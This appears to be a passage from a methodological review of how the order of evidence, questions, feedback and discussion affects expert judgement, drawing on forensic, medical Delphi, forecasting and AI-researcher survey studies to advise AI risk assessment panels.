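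Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields in which outside information influenced people's judgements. Those studies are good evidence of a problem, but far fewer experiments have tested whether changing the order of evidence solves it.

### A test of the remedy

*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) is one of the few such studies. It concerns assessments of the risk that a convicted offender will commit another crime. This is closer to AI risk assessment than fingerprint examination is, because assessors estimate a degree of risk and have to combine a structured score with other information.

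The 308 participants, most of whom had no experience of risk assessment, first watched a 90-second video about a standard scale for predicting reoffending. They then read about a fictional man serving four years for raping a colleague and filled in four items of the scale, including his age at release and his criminal record. The researchers told everyone the correct score, which indicated a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years. Finally, the participants said whether their own assessment would match the score or be above or below it.

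Some participants also read facts that made the man look worse but that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for his victim. One group never saw these facts, another saw them before using the scale, and a third saw them only after learning the score.

| Group | When they read the irrelevant facts | Departed from the score | Made an error on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (106 people) | Never | 48% | 19% |
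| Complete (99 people) | Before using the scale | 76% | 32% |
| Sequential (103 people) | After learning the score | 72% | 23% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the score thought the risk was higher, so the irrelevant facts clearly had an effect. Oberlader and Verschuere measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios in the committee example. When they stopped collecting data, the results were 22.76 times as likely if the irrelevant facts biased people as if they did not, and 6.45 times as likely if the delay gave no protection as if it did. Excluding a few unreliable participants changed these figures to 21.53 and 7.55.

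The evidence on delay is weaker than the evidence on bias. When Oberlader and Verschuere looked only at people who had filled in the scale correctly, the Bayes factor for bias rose to about 190, while the Bayes factor against any benefit from the delay fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence. Still, the difference between 76% and 72% is too small to matter much in practice.

The complete and sequential groups read the same material in different orders and reached nearly the same final judgement, so the experiment found almost no order effect. This result fits the belief-adjustment model poorly. The model predicts a recency effect, so the sequential group, which read the damaging facts last, should have moved further from the score than the complete group. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest that people trusted their own impression over the scale, regardless of when they formed it, because nobody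 had given them a rule for combining the two. Most of those who raised their risk rating after seeing the irrelevant facts cited those facts as the reason. Professionals also regularly override scores from such scales, almost always upwards, which makes their predictions less accurate.

Telling people to ignore the facts might not have worked either. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a 2006 analysis of 48 results from mock trials and similar experiments, in which evidence ruled inadmissible still influenced jurors who had been told to disregard it.

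### The dispute over the test

Kukucka (one of the two designers of LSU-E) and Quigley-McBride argued in a commentary that the study gave too pessimistic a picture of the procedure. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answered them point by point in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

The critics' main objection was that LSU-E removes irrelevant information rather than just delaying it. By that standard, only the blind group followed the procedure, and it stayed much closer to the score. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists who assess offenders usually can't work this way, because they have to read the whole file, there are few rules about what is relevant, and German law obliges them to assess each case individually. Both sides seem right, so the conclusion is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. Withholding irrelevant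 information helps, but postponing it may not, and some assessors can only postpone it.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that the researchers had told everyone the correct score, which doesn't happen in real casework. Oberlader and Verschuere said they wanted all participants to start from the same baseline. But the feedback may have hidden a benefit of sequencing. Sequencing is meant to protect the early analysis from contamination, and the feedback corrected any mistakes in that analysis before people gave their final view. In the published counts, 32% of people who had already read the irrelevant facts made an error on the scale, compared with 21% of everyone else. This may be a sign of contamination, but the researchers did not test the difference, and the extra reading may simply have distracted people.

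The critics' remaining point was that the design could not show how participants' thinking changed as new facts came in. Oberlader and Verschuere accept this and suggest having participants think aloud. They also want the whole procedure tested on experts, including the written record of each change of mind. Until someone runs those tests, the case for LSU-E rests more on evidence of bias than on evidence that the procedure corrects it.

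### What carries over to AI panels

The auditing results apply best to AI risk assessment when one person reads a few long, conflicting reports. The auditors were professionals working with realistic material, and they estimated the chance of a bad outcome within a year, a task similar in form to an AI risk estimate. AI assessors may be more vulnerable to order effects, since auditors assess companies routinely and nobody has assessed many catastrophic AI risks. But the auditors spent only part of a training course on a case, while an AI assessor may have weeks. That could weaken recency if the assessor rereads the reports, or strengthen it if they have forgotten the first report by the time the last one arrives.

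Almost all of these studies measured people who judged alone. If several people read the reports in the same order, averaging their estimates would reduce the scatter between individuals but not remove the order effect, because they would all share the lean towards the last report. Discussion might correct that lean if someone goes back to an early report and argues for it, or strengthen it if the last report is the only one everybody remembers well enough to talk about. We can't tell from experiments on solitary auditors which is more likely.

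The lessons AI panels can take from forensic science depend on how narrow the question is. A tester can judge whether a ransomware program works without knowing what worries the expert panel, which result would delay the release, or who is paying for the evaluation. Oberlader and Verschuere describe a forensic psychology experiment in which trained practitioners rated an offender's risk higher when they believed they had been hired by the prosecution rather than the defence. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they used a highly standardised scale.

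A committee estimating the overall risk is like the psychologist with the whole file. Almost everything is relevant to its estimate, including the panel's fears and the developer's plans for protecting the model, so little can be withheld. The reoffending experiment suggests that putting the test results first won't stop later impressions from changing the final estimate. Oberlader and Verschuere did not test AI experts or a representative sample of professionals, but they see no reason for experts to behave differently. The legal study found order effects in both lawyers and lay people. Oberlader and Verschuere think it might help to have standards for when an assessor may depart from a structured score and by how much. An AI committee could agree, before reading the other evidence, which kinds of evidence would justify departing from an estimate based on the tests.

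## Does the order of questions and rounds inside an expert survey change the ranking of risks?

The auditors and forensic assessors in those experiments were reacting to evidence. Experts who fill in a questionnaire may get no new evidence, but their answer to one question can still affect their answer to the next. In the American poll about Clinton and Gore, Gore's lead in perceived honesty was much smaller when respondents judged each man second than when they judged each man first. Survey researchers call this a consistency effect, because people bring their later answer closer to their earlier one. They call it a contrast effect if the later answer moves further away.

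### A trial that swapped the halves of a questionnaire

The most direct evidence comes from a Delphi survey in medicine. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey used to help draw up a short list of outcomes that every trial of surgery for oesophageal cancer should measure. The first-round questionnaire listed 38 outcomes that patients report themselves, mostly about quality of life after leaving hospital, and 30 clinical outcomes such as survival. Patients and health professionals rated each one from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning "essential".

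A computer randomly chose which block of questions each person saw first, and the order within each block stayed the same. 116 patients and 71 professionals returned the questionnaire. The table shows the share of outcomes that the median respondent rated essential.

| Respondents and outcomes | Block came first | Block came last |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, patient-reported outcomes | 65.8% | 89.5% |
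| Patients, clinical outcomes | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Professionals, patient-reported outcomes | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Professionals, clinical outcomes | 66.7% | 78.3% |

Patients rated almost all the clinical outcomes as essential whether these came first or last. But they rated 23.7 percentage points more of the patient-reported outcomes as essential when these came last (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 40.8), which shrank the gap between the two kinds of outcome from 31 points to 7. This is a consistency effect. Patients seem to have kept giving high ratings after rating a long list of medical events highly.

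Among professionals the gap grew from 10 points to 18. That looks like a contrast effect, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.357). The professionals who answered each version may also have differed to begin with, because only 52% returned the version that opened with clinical outcomes (65% after a reminder), compared with 83% for the other version. Brookes and colleagues suggest that professionals who saw the patient-reported outcomes first may have felt compelled to reply that these weren't the most important ones. The opening questions of an AI survey could likewise influence which experts finish it.

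Earlier survey research suggests that moderately knowledgeable people tend to make their answers consistent with earlier ones, while experts tend to contrast them. If so, AI specialists might exaggerate the differences between risks in their own field and understate those between risks in other fields. The trial offers mixed support for this idea, because the nurses among the professionals showed a consistency effect, though there were only 17 of them.

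### How an item disappears

An outcome went forward to the second round if at least 70% of a group rated it 7 or more and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or less. When Brookes and colleagues applied this rule to each version separately, 18 of the 68 outcomes (26%) passed under only one order among patients, as did 20 (29%) among professionals. The actual survey was more generous and kept any outcome that passed in either group, but whether 16 outcomes (24%) were kept still depended on the order.

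Chance alone would produce some of this disagreement. If exactly 70% of all patients consider an outcome essential, two random groups of about 58 patients will fall on opposite sides of the 70% cutoff roughly half the time. But chance doesn't explain the patients' results well, because all 16 of the patient-reported outcomes kept in only one version were kept in the version where they came last. The patients who saw that version kept slightly fewer clinical outcomes than the other group, so they weren't more willing to keep outcomes in general.

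The professionals' results are harder to interpret. The group that saw the patient-reported outcomes first kept 17 outcomes that the other group dropped, and dropped only 3 that the other group kept. It kept more outcomes of both kinds, so the position of a block can't fully explain the result. Differences in who replied may be part of the explanation.

The order changed which outcomes made the shortlist but didn't reverse the broad ranking, since patients and professionals both rated more clinical outcomes essential in either version. In an AI risk assessment, a change to the shortlist could matter more than a swap between first and second place. If the order of questions leads a survey to drop attacks on infusion pumps after its first round, the experts never reconsider them, and a red team that takes its brief from the final list may never test them.

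Brookes and colleagues recommend giving different people different orders and combining their answers, as they did for the real list, which should at least partly cancel out the position effects. They tested only the order of the two blocks, so they may have missed smaller effects within each block, and they studied only one country and one disease. An online survey of 24 AI risks could shuffle the whole list for each expert, but a meeting has only one agenda, so its organisers would need several meetings to vary the order.

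Shuffling doesn't show which answers are better. Some survey researchers prefer to use only the answers people gave before they had anything to compare with. Brookes and colleagues doubt that this suits a priority list, because nobody can judge whether an outcome is a priority without considering the alternatives. The same argument applies to a ranking of AI risks but not to a probability, because the chance that AI helps someone cause a pandemic doesn't depend on whether the previous question was about copyright or nuclear war.

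### What people see between rounds

The second round of a Delphi survey has a different problem because people answer it after seeing a summary of the first. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested how much the choice of summary matters in surveys about colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. After the first round, half the participants saw the average ratings of only their own group, either patients or professionals, while the other half saw both groups' ratings separately.

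Participants changed their ratings of about half the items whichever summary they saw, and by similar amounts. (The professionals in the oesophageal survey changed more than three quarters.) But the changes didn't lead to the same list. Depending on the survey and the group, between 3% and 22% of items survived under one kind of feedback only. Patients and professionals also agreed more often about which items to keep when they had seen each other's ratings:

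| Survey | Agreement after seeing own group's ratings | Agreement after seeing both groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

In the colorectal survey, patients rated passing blood 7 out of 9 on average in the first round, and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' rating, which looks like ordinary persuasion. But professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, and patients who saw this were less likely to call it essential (56%, compared with 74% of those who didn't). Either result could be partly chance, because the two groups had only 42 and 44 patients and there were 46 items to compare.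 Still, organisers can't assume that feedback just pulls everyone towards the average.

Feedback can also determine which questions people get. In the oesophageal survey, professionals who saw both groups' ratings received a second questionnaire with all 51 items that either group had kept. Those who saw only their own group's ratings received just the 36 items that professionals had kept, so they had no chance to be persuaded about the other 15.

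These trials varied what people saw, not the order of the rounds. They suggest that an early group of experts could influence a later group through the summary alone, without the pressures of spoken discussion. They don't show that more agreement means a better list, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

### The 2026 survey of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi survey of AI experts gave more elaborate feedback, adding to the histograms an AI-generated summary and, below it, the experts' anonymous comments. In a published example, about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the summary began with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and ended with those who found the risk implausible. However, the first comment below it came from someone who doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet. A hurried expert could have come away with a different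 impression depending on whether they started with the summary or the comments.

The questionnaire also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time. This is sensible in a survey with hundreds of ratings, but an expert who changes nothing carries any order effect from September into the final results in November. The medical trial suggests that such effects can last. Brookes and colleagues found similar patterns in the second round, in which people saw the questions in the same order as before.

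Saeri and colleagues do not say in their methods section what order experts saw the 24 risks in, or whether it varied between experts. They also describe no comparison group that saw the questions or feedback in a different order. Their published rankings therefore can't show whether order mattered. Others may be able to use their public data to measure how far the ratings moved between rounds, but movement alone would not reveal an order effect. Dropout could explain some of the movement, since 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. There is some evidence in the medical literature that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out of a Delphi survey.

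The near-tie at the top of the ranking extends to false information in fifth place, which had an average score of 3.44 out of 5. If experts had moved just 5 of their 100 percentage points for this risk up by one level of harm, its score would have risen by 0.05, enough to tie for first. Such small shifts affect the full ranking less, because scores below the top five are more spread out and Saeri and colleagues reported results for all 24 risks instead of dropping some along the way. If a developer used the ranking to choose five risks for testing, small shifts could again affect which risks were dropped.

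Experts also rated each risk twice, once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective protections. Average severity ratings were 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with the protections. A consistency effect could have shrunk this difference, and a contrast effect could have inflated it.

Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th when experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. This gap is not evidence of an order effect, because both the question and the people answering it changed. Any expert could name any of the 24 risks as a top concern, whereas only those with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been especially salient, or that experts cared about harms that the severity scale didn't fully capture.

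### Wording and order in surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys of AI researchers have tested wording more thoroughly than order. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and randomly gave them different versions of many questions. The forecasts are out of date because AI has advanced so much since then, but the differences between versions are still informative.

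The biggest difference between forecasts may be partly an order effect. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. The second group had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant.

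But Grace and colleagues point out that the two versions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may have thought that occupations involve more physical work than tasks do. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to put the same question about occupations before the specific jobs for half the respondents and after them for the rest. The mixture of formats was deliberate. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an earlier survey in the series, describes asking about human-level AI in several ways to reduce the noise from unknown framing biases.

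The pure wording effects were also large. When researchers named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for fixed years instead, it was 34 years away. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10% when it was specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since failure of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. But adding research on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research did not significantly change how much priority people wanted safety research to have.

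Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on the question format. The estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers may be less suggestible because they are used to working with numbers. But a questionnaire that asks about asteroids before AI might unintentionally supply the same kind of comparison.

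### People and models that grade red-team results

Order can also affect the test results that experts later read. After a red-teaming exercise, someone has to decide which of the model's outputs were harmful, often by working through hundreds. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that people's ratings sometimes moved closer to the previous item and sometimes further from it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites similar findings by Beck and colleagues (2024) for hate speech and offensive language, which is close to what red-team graders look for. In the Estonian project, one person scoring texts for subjectivity noticed that they gave lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

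A grader who has just read ten working pieces of malware might therefore dismiss a half-working one that would have alarmed them at the start of the day. In the hospital example, the red team reported ransomware in 3 of 20 attempts. If graders had also counted two borderline attempts as successes, the rate would have been 25% instead of 15%, and the committee could not have seen why.

AI models that act as graders may have a similar weakness. *AMEL* (2026), a paper on how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, describes a test in which models judged 21 items in a single conversation. The clear "yes" items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clear "no" items, and the proportion of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the 14th item. The paper attributes this to the models' own earlier answers, but a perfect judge would also have said "no" more often as the items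 changed. The comparison with a mixed order is better evidence, because mixing the items produced significantly different judgements overall and no trend by position. However, mixing also shifted the answers towards "no", so it is not a complete remedy. Evaluators can avoid the problem by having the model grade each output in a new conversation, where it has no earlier answers to react to. Human graders can't forget what they have just read, so the nearest equivalent is to give several people the same outputs in different random orders and compare their grades.

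## Should experts give their own estimates before they talk to each other?

Experts in a Delphi survey answer alone before they see anyone else's ratings. Committees often talk first. For example, the chair asks how worried everyone is about ransomware, someone says "about 5%", and the other members hear that number before they have thought of their own. The chair could instead collect a private estimate from each member before opening the discussion. This adds a step as well as changing the order, because the members still give a final estimate after they have talked.

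### How the procedures work

Researchers call this approach estimate-talk-estimate. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, describe three steps. First, each person writes down an estimate alone. The group then discusses the problem without any set structure. Finally, each person writes a second estimate alone, and the organisers combine these second estimates, for example by taking the median, without requiring the group to agree.

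The IDEA protocol is a more detailed version, and its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Hemming and Burgman, in *Who to Trust?*, explain how it works:

1. The organisers recruit a varied group of experts and write questions with numerical answers.
2. Each expert investigates the questions and privately gives a best estimate, with a lower and an upper bound.
3. The organisers show the experts how their estimates compare.
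4. A facilitator leads a discussion in which the experts question one another's evidence and sort out different readings of the questions.
5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare IDEA with two other established protocols. All three start with private estimates and allow earlier conversation mainly to clear up misunderstandings about the questions. Cooke's classical model has no discussion after the estimates, and usually gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, the experts discuss their estimates and agree on one answer. It is encouraging that the designers all chose to start with private estimates, but Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large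 enough to compare the protocols properly.

### What a private estimate protects

The usual argument for private estimates is that independent errors cancel out. Suppose nine experts each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 percentage points, and are as likely to be too high as too low. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 20 divided by the square root of 9, or about 7 points. If the experts have influenced one another, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of ρ between any two experts' errors, the typical error of the average is

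20 × √[(1 − ρ)/9 + ρ]

If discussion leaves the experts' errors with a correlation of 0.3, and each expert's typical error is still 20 points, the error of the group's average is about 12 points. That is slightly worse than the average of three experts whose errors are independent. Recruiting more people would barely help, because the error can't fall below 11 points however many take part. Discussion could still be worthwhile if it made each expert more accurate, but here it would have to cut each person's typical error from 20 points to about 11 just to make up for the lost independence.

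This argument supports averaging the experts' first estimates. It doesn't directly support estimate-talk-estimate, which uses the estimates experts give after a discussion, as an ordinary meeting would. Giving a first estimate can improve the second only if it improves the discussion in between.

Collecting estimates before discussion could help preserve information that only one person has. Graefe and Armstrong list familiar problems with meetings: groups follow a narrow train of thought, forceful people have too much influence, and less confident or junior members keep their doubts to themselves. On the hospital panel, a technician who knows about infusion pumps might listen to forty minutes of discussion about fraudulent emails and decide that pumps are off the topic. If she had already written down an estimate of 15% while everyone else wrote 3%, the facilitator would have a reason to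 ask her why.

The same idea works for lists of risks. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes using IDEA to choose among emerging issues in biological engineering. Participants submitted their own issues, scored the collected list privately, discussed it, and scored it again. A technician could add infusion pumps to such a list before the discussion settled on other risks.

Private first estimates also give researchers a baseline for measuring how discussion changes experts' views. Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, asked experts about threats to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and wildlife in two New Zealand bays. The experts scored the threats in individual interviews, attended a workshop and then scored them again privately. Among the 14 who completed both rounds of scoring, best estimates became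 more alike, but each expert's range of plausible values widened. Groupthink should have made the experts more certain, so the wider ranges are evidence against it. Without the interviews, Singh and colleagues would have seen that the experts agreed after the workshop but would not have known that their ranges had widened.

Some of that agreement came from clearer language. Several experts had blamed agriculture when they meant the sediment it washes into the sea, and after the workshop they scored sediment instead. But nobody knows the true size of these threats, so the study can't show whether the second scores were more accurate.

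### Groups that talk first

*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) describes a direct test that Gustafson and colleagues ran in 1973. Groups judged how much more likely a person of a given height was to be a man than a woman, a question with a known answer. Some groups talked and then gave private estimates. Others differed only in that they also gave private estimates before talking. The researchers also tested Delphi groups and people who never interacted.

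The groups that estimated first came closest to the true ratios, and the Delphi groups did worst. Seaver ranks the four methods but doesn't report how much they differed in accuracy, so the benefit of estimating first may have been small.

Two experiments in 1975 found much smaller differences between methods than the 1973 experiment had. Gough asked general knowledge questions and found small differences. Fischer asked people to predict students' university grades from their school records and found virtually none. But according to Seaver, the discussion groups in Gough's experiment also made private estimates first, and Fischer used the same types of groups. If so, neither experiment had groups that talked first, so neither could show what happens without a private estimate. Fischer's *When oracles fail* (1981) concludes that the choice between averaging, discussion to consensus, Delphi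 and estimate-talk-estimate makes no substantial practical difference. It may well report Fischer's 1975 experiment, in which case it isn't separate evidence.

Fischer also suggested that the 1973 result depended on how Gustafson and colleagues measured error, because a large difference between two likelihood ratios can be a small difference in probability. If the odds start even, a ratio of 50 gives a probability of 98% and a ratio of 100 gives 99%. This is a fair point about guessing someone's sex from their height, but it applies less well to rare catastrophes. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the same two ratios give 0.5% and 1%, and a developer should care whether a risk is twice as large.

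Graefe and Armstrong ran a larger comparison with 227 students in 44 small groups. The students estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. Groups that met and agreed on answers were off by 7.21 percentage points on average, compared with 5.92 for groups that used estimate-talk-estimate. The study also tested Delphi and prediction markets, and the four methods did not differ significantly overall. Estimate-talk-estimate was significantly more accurate than a plain meeting on one question and significantly less accurate on another.

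Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the plain meetings had to agree on one answer while the other groups used the median of their members' final private estimates, and taking the median could itself have improved the score. The task also gave private estimates little chance to help, because the students had no ranks to worry about and all drew on much the same general knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when people know different things.

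The strongest recent evidence comes from studies of pairs. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* reports that, in every type of task, discussion greatly harmed accuracy when the two people had not made independent estimates first, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When they did estimate first, discussion beat simple averaging on questions where the answer could be almost any number, because the pairs caught huge mistakes, and did as well as averaging on questions where the answer had natural limits, as a percentage does. In an earlier experiment, pairs who went straight to a joint estimate had an average error of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two people who had worked separately.

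Somebody is more likely to suggest a very different number in a group of nine than in a pair, but it is also easier to stay silent in a larger group. These results suggest that a private first estimate is a sensible precaution, particularly since it takes only a few minutes, but they don't show how much a panel of AI experts would gain from it.

### Whether the discussion adds anything

A panel might skip the discussion if the average of its first estimates is already good. Seaver tested this with groups of four, mostly graduate students, who always began with private estimates. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect forecaster earns 1, the simple average of their probabilities scored 0.562 before any interaction and 0.577 afterwards, a negligible gain. Interaction also made the groups' probabilities more extreme and less well calibrated, so events they called 90% likely, for example,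 happened less than 90% of the time.

In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) gave 324 students problems such as estimating how many dollar bills weigh a pound. Groups that estimated, talked and estimated again were less accurate than the averaged estimates of people who worked alone, yet their members liked their method best. Confidence rose over the three rounds of estimates, which Boje and Murnighan thought might be due to groupthink. But it also rose among the people who worked alone, so answering the same question again may itself make people more confident.

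Other research is more favourable to discussion. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a 2018 study in which groups of five that talked after answering privately did better than the average of a much larger crowd's private answers. Later studies tested Fermi estimation, which means breaking a hard quantity into parts that are easier to estimate. Groups that used this method made smaller errors, but people who used it alone did not get the same benefit. The hospital panel could use it by separately estimating how many criminals would try an attack, how many would get in, and how many hospitals could restore their computers from backups.

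The content of the discussion may therefore matter as much as its timing. A virologist and a security engineer might have a lot to teach each other, unlike students who all half-remember the same facts.

### Real experts and the Great Barrier Reef

In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017), Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested IDEA on forecasts of geopolitical events. It performed well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Hanea and colleagues thought the discussion helped by clarifying the questions and letting people share what they knew.

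*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) shows in more detail what changes between the two estimates. It reports a test with 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a particular reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round by email. The organisers divided them into eight groups, sent each group a graph of its members' anonymous estimates, and circulated their comments for ten days. Fifty-eight people completed the second round. The organisers could later check the answers to 13 of the questions, and scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the largest possible error.

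| Whose estimate | Median error before discussion | Median error after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Averages of the eight groups | 0.032 | 0.027 |

Before any discussion, averaging the private estimates removed about a quarter of the typical individual's error. Discussion then improved the groups' averages by half that amount. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. But when the groups' averages changed, they moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%). The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time after discussion, up from 69%.

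Some of the biggest improvements came from correcting blunders. One participant had estimated 60 starfish for each two-minute survey tow, then realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. This fits the finding from pairs that discussion is most useful for catching huge errors on questions without a natural upper limit.

The study had no group that talked first, so it can't show that the private estimate made the discussion better. It also had no group that simply answered twice, so part of the improvement on the reef could have come from reconsidering. In Boje and Murnighan's data, people who worked alone also tended to get closer to the right answers over successive rounds, although that trend was statistically weak.

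### Do people stick to what they wrote?

The main objection to private first estimates is that experts may become attached to them. Someone who has written down 3% may then look for reasons to keep it, even if it began as a passing thought. The reef experts revised their best estimates on a median of only 3 of the 14 questions. In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues say that in a few IDEA data sets, experts anchored strongly on their first judgements and changed them only when they heard good reasons.

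The reef results suggest that experts, by changing their estimates only for good reasons, changed them too little. After ten days of discussion, the typical expert's error (0.035) was still larger than the error of the groups' averages before it (0.032). Many experts would probably have done at least as well by copying their group's average. The gap is small, though, and they couldn't know in advance that the average would be good.

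Stubbornness matters less if the organisers average everyone's final answers. If one expert stays too low and another stays too high, their errors can still cancel out, and their reluctance to move keeps some of the independence that discussion would otherwise remove. Stubbornness is more of a problem for a panel that has to reach a consensus, or for a company that relies on one senior person's judgement.

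The procedure may also affect how firmly people hold to their first estimates. In the reef study, participants used code names and received a blank form for the second round, whereas Saeri and colleagues pre-filled their experts' earlier answers. In the usual form of estimate-talk-estimate, people announce their first numbers to the group, so anyone who changes their mind does so in front of colleagues. A public number is probably harder to abandon than an anonymous one, but none of these experiments isolated that difference.

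### Voting one at a time or all at once

When a committee ends with a vote, it also matters whether members vote in turn or all at once. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees, which advise on questions such as whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, used to vote one member at a time. In the late 2000s the agency switched to simultaneous voting so that members couldn't see each other's votes before casting their own.

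A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose 11 members each read the evidence correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, and don't discuss it. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and the first two vote against the drug. The third member leans in favour, but trusts the other two as much as herself, so she should vote no because two of the three readings are against. The fourth member therefore learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after that. If the first two members misread the evidence, their mistake can decide the whole vote. As a result, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time when members vote in turn.

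Real committees talk before they vote, so members already know something about their colleagues' views. The order of voting could therefore matter less than it does in the model. Simultaneous voting prevents members from being influenced by each other's votes, but not by the earlier discussion. To get views unaffected by either, a committee would also have to collect each member's view privately before the discussion.

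### Two attempts to settle the argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has run two projects in which people gave estimates of AI risk and then tried to persuade one another. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. There were four stages:

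1. Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons alone.
2. They discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. They continued in mixed teams.
4. They read the forecasts and arguments of another team, and could revise their own forecasts again.

Prizes rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, yet the AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. These forecasts are dated too, but the groups' limited convergence is more relevant here than thePercentages themselves.

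The first-stage forecasts were private, but they weren't fully independent. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. If people anchored on that figure, their errors would have been correlated before the discussion began. The discussion may also have been too thin to change many minds. One superforecaster complained afterwards that the organisers had spread it over 59 questions, and another participant recalled that only about a third of their group took part.

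The second project, in April and May 2023, dealt with some of these problems. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to look for the sources of their disagreement. They had eight weeks and one main subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

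| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The odds for the concerned median were about 330 times those for the sceptical median at the start and about 210 times at the end. On a scale where each doubling of the odds counts equally, the gap shrank by only about 8%. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

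One interpretation is that it hardly matters whether experts estimate AI risk before or after they talk, because their views rest on assumptions that conversation is unlikely to change. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. Two people with such different starting points can hear the same arguments, give them the same weight and still end up far apart. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which doesn't require people to start with the same odds.

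The other interpretation is that giving estimates first made participants less willing to change them. Participants in both projects gave numbers before the discussion, and the second project also sorted them into opposing camps, which could have made changing sides feel like a defeat. Neither project had a group that talked before estimating, so their results can't show which interpretation is right.

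Adding one would not have fully settled the matter. The organisers of the second project chose people because they already disagreed, and many had probably arrived at a rough figure long before they were asked to write it down. Delaying the first written estimate would test the effect of recording a number, but many of these people would probably still start with a figure in mind. A panel on a new and narrower question, such as whether a particular model can help amateurs attack a hospital, would be a better place to look for an effect, because fewer members would arrive with an answer.

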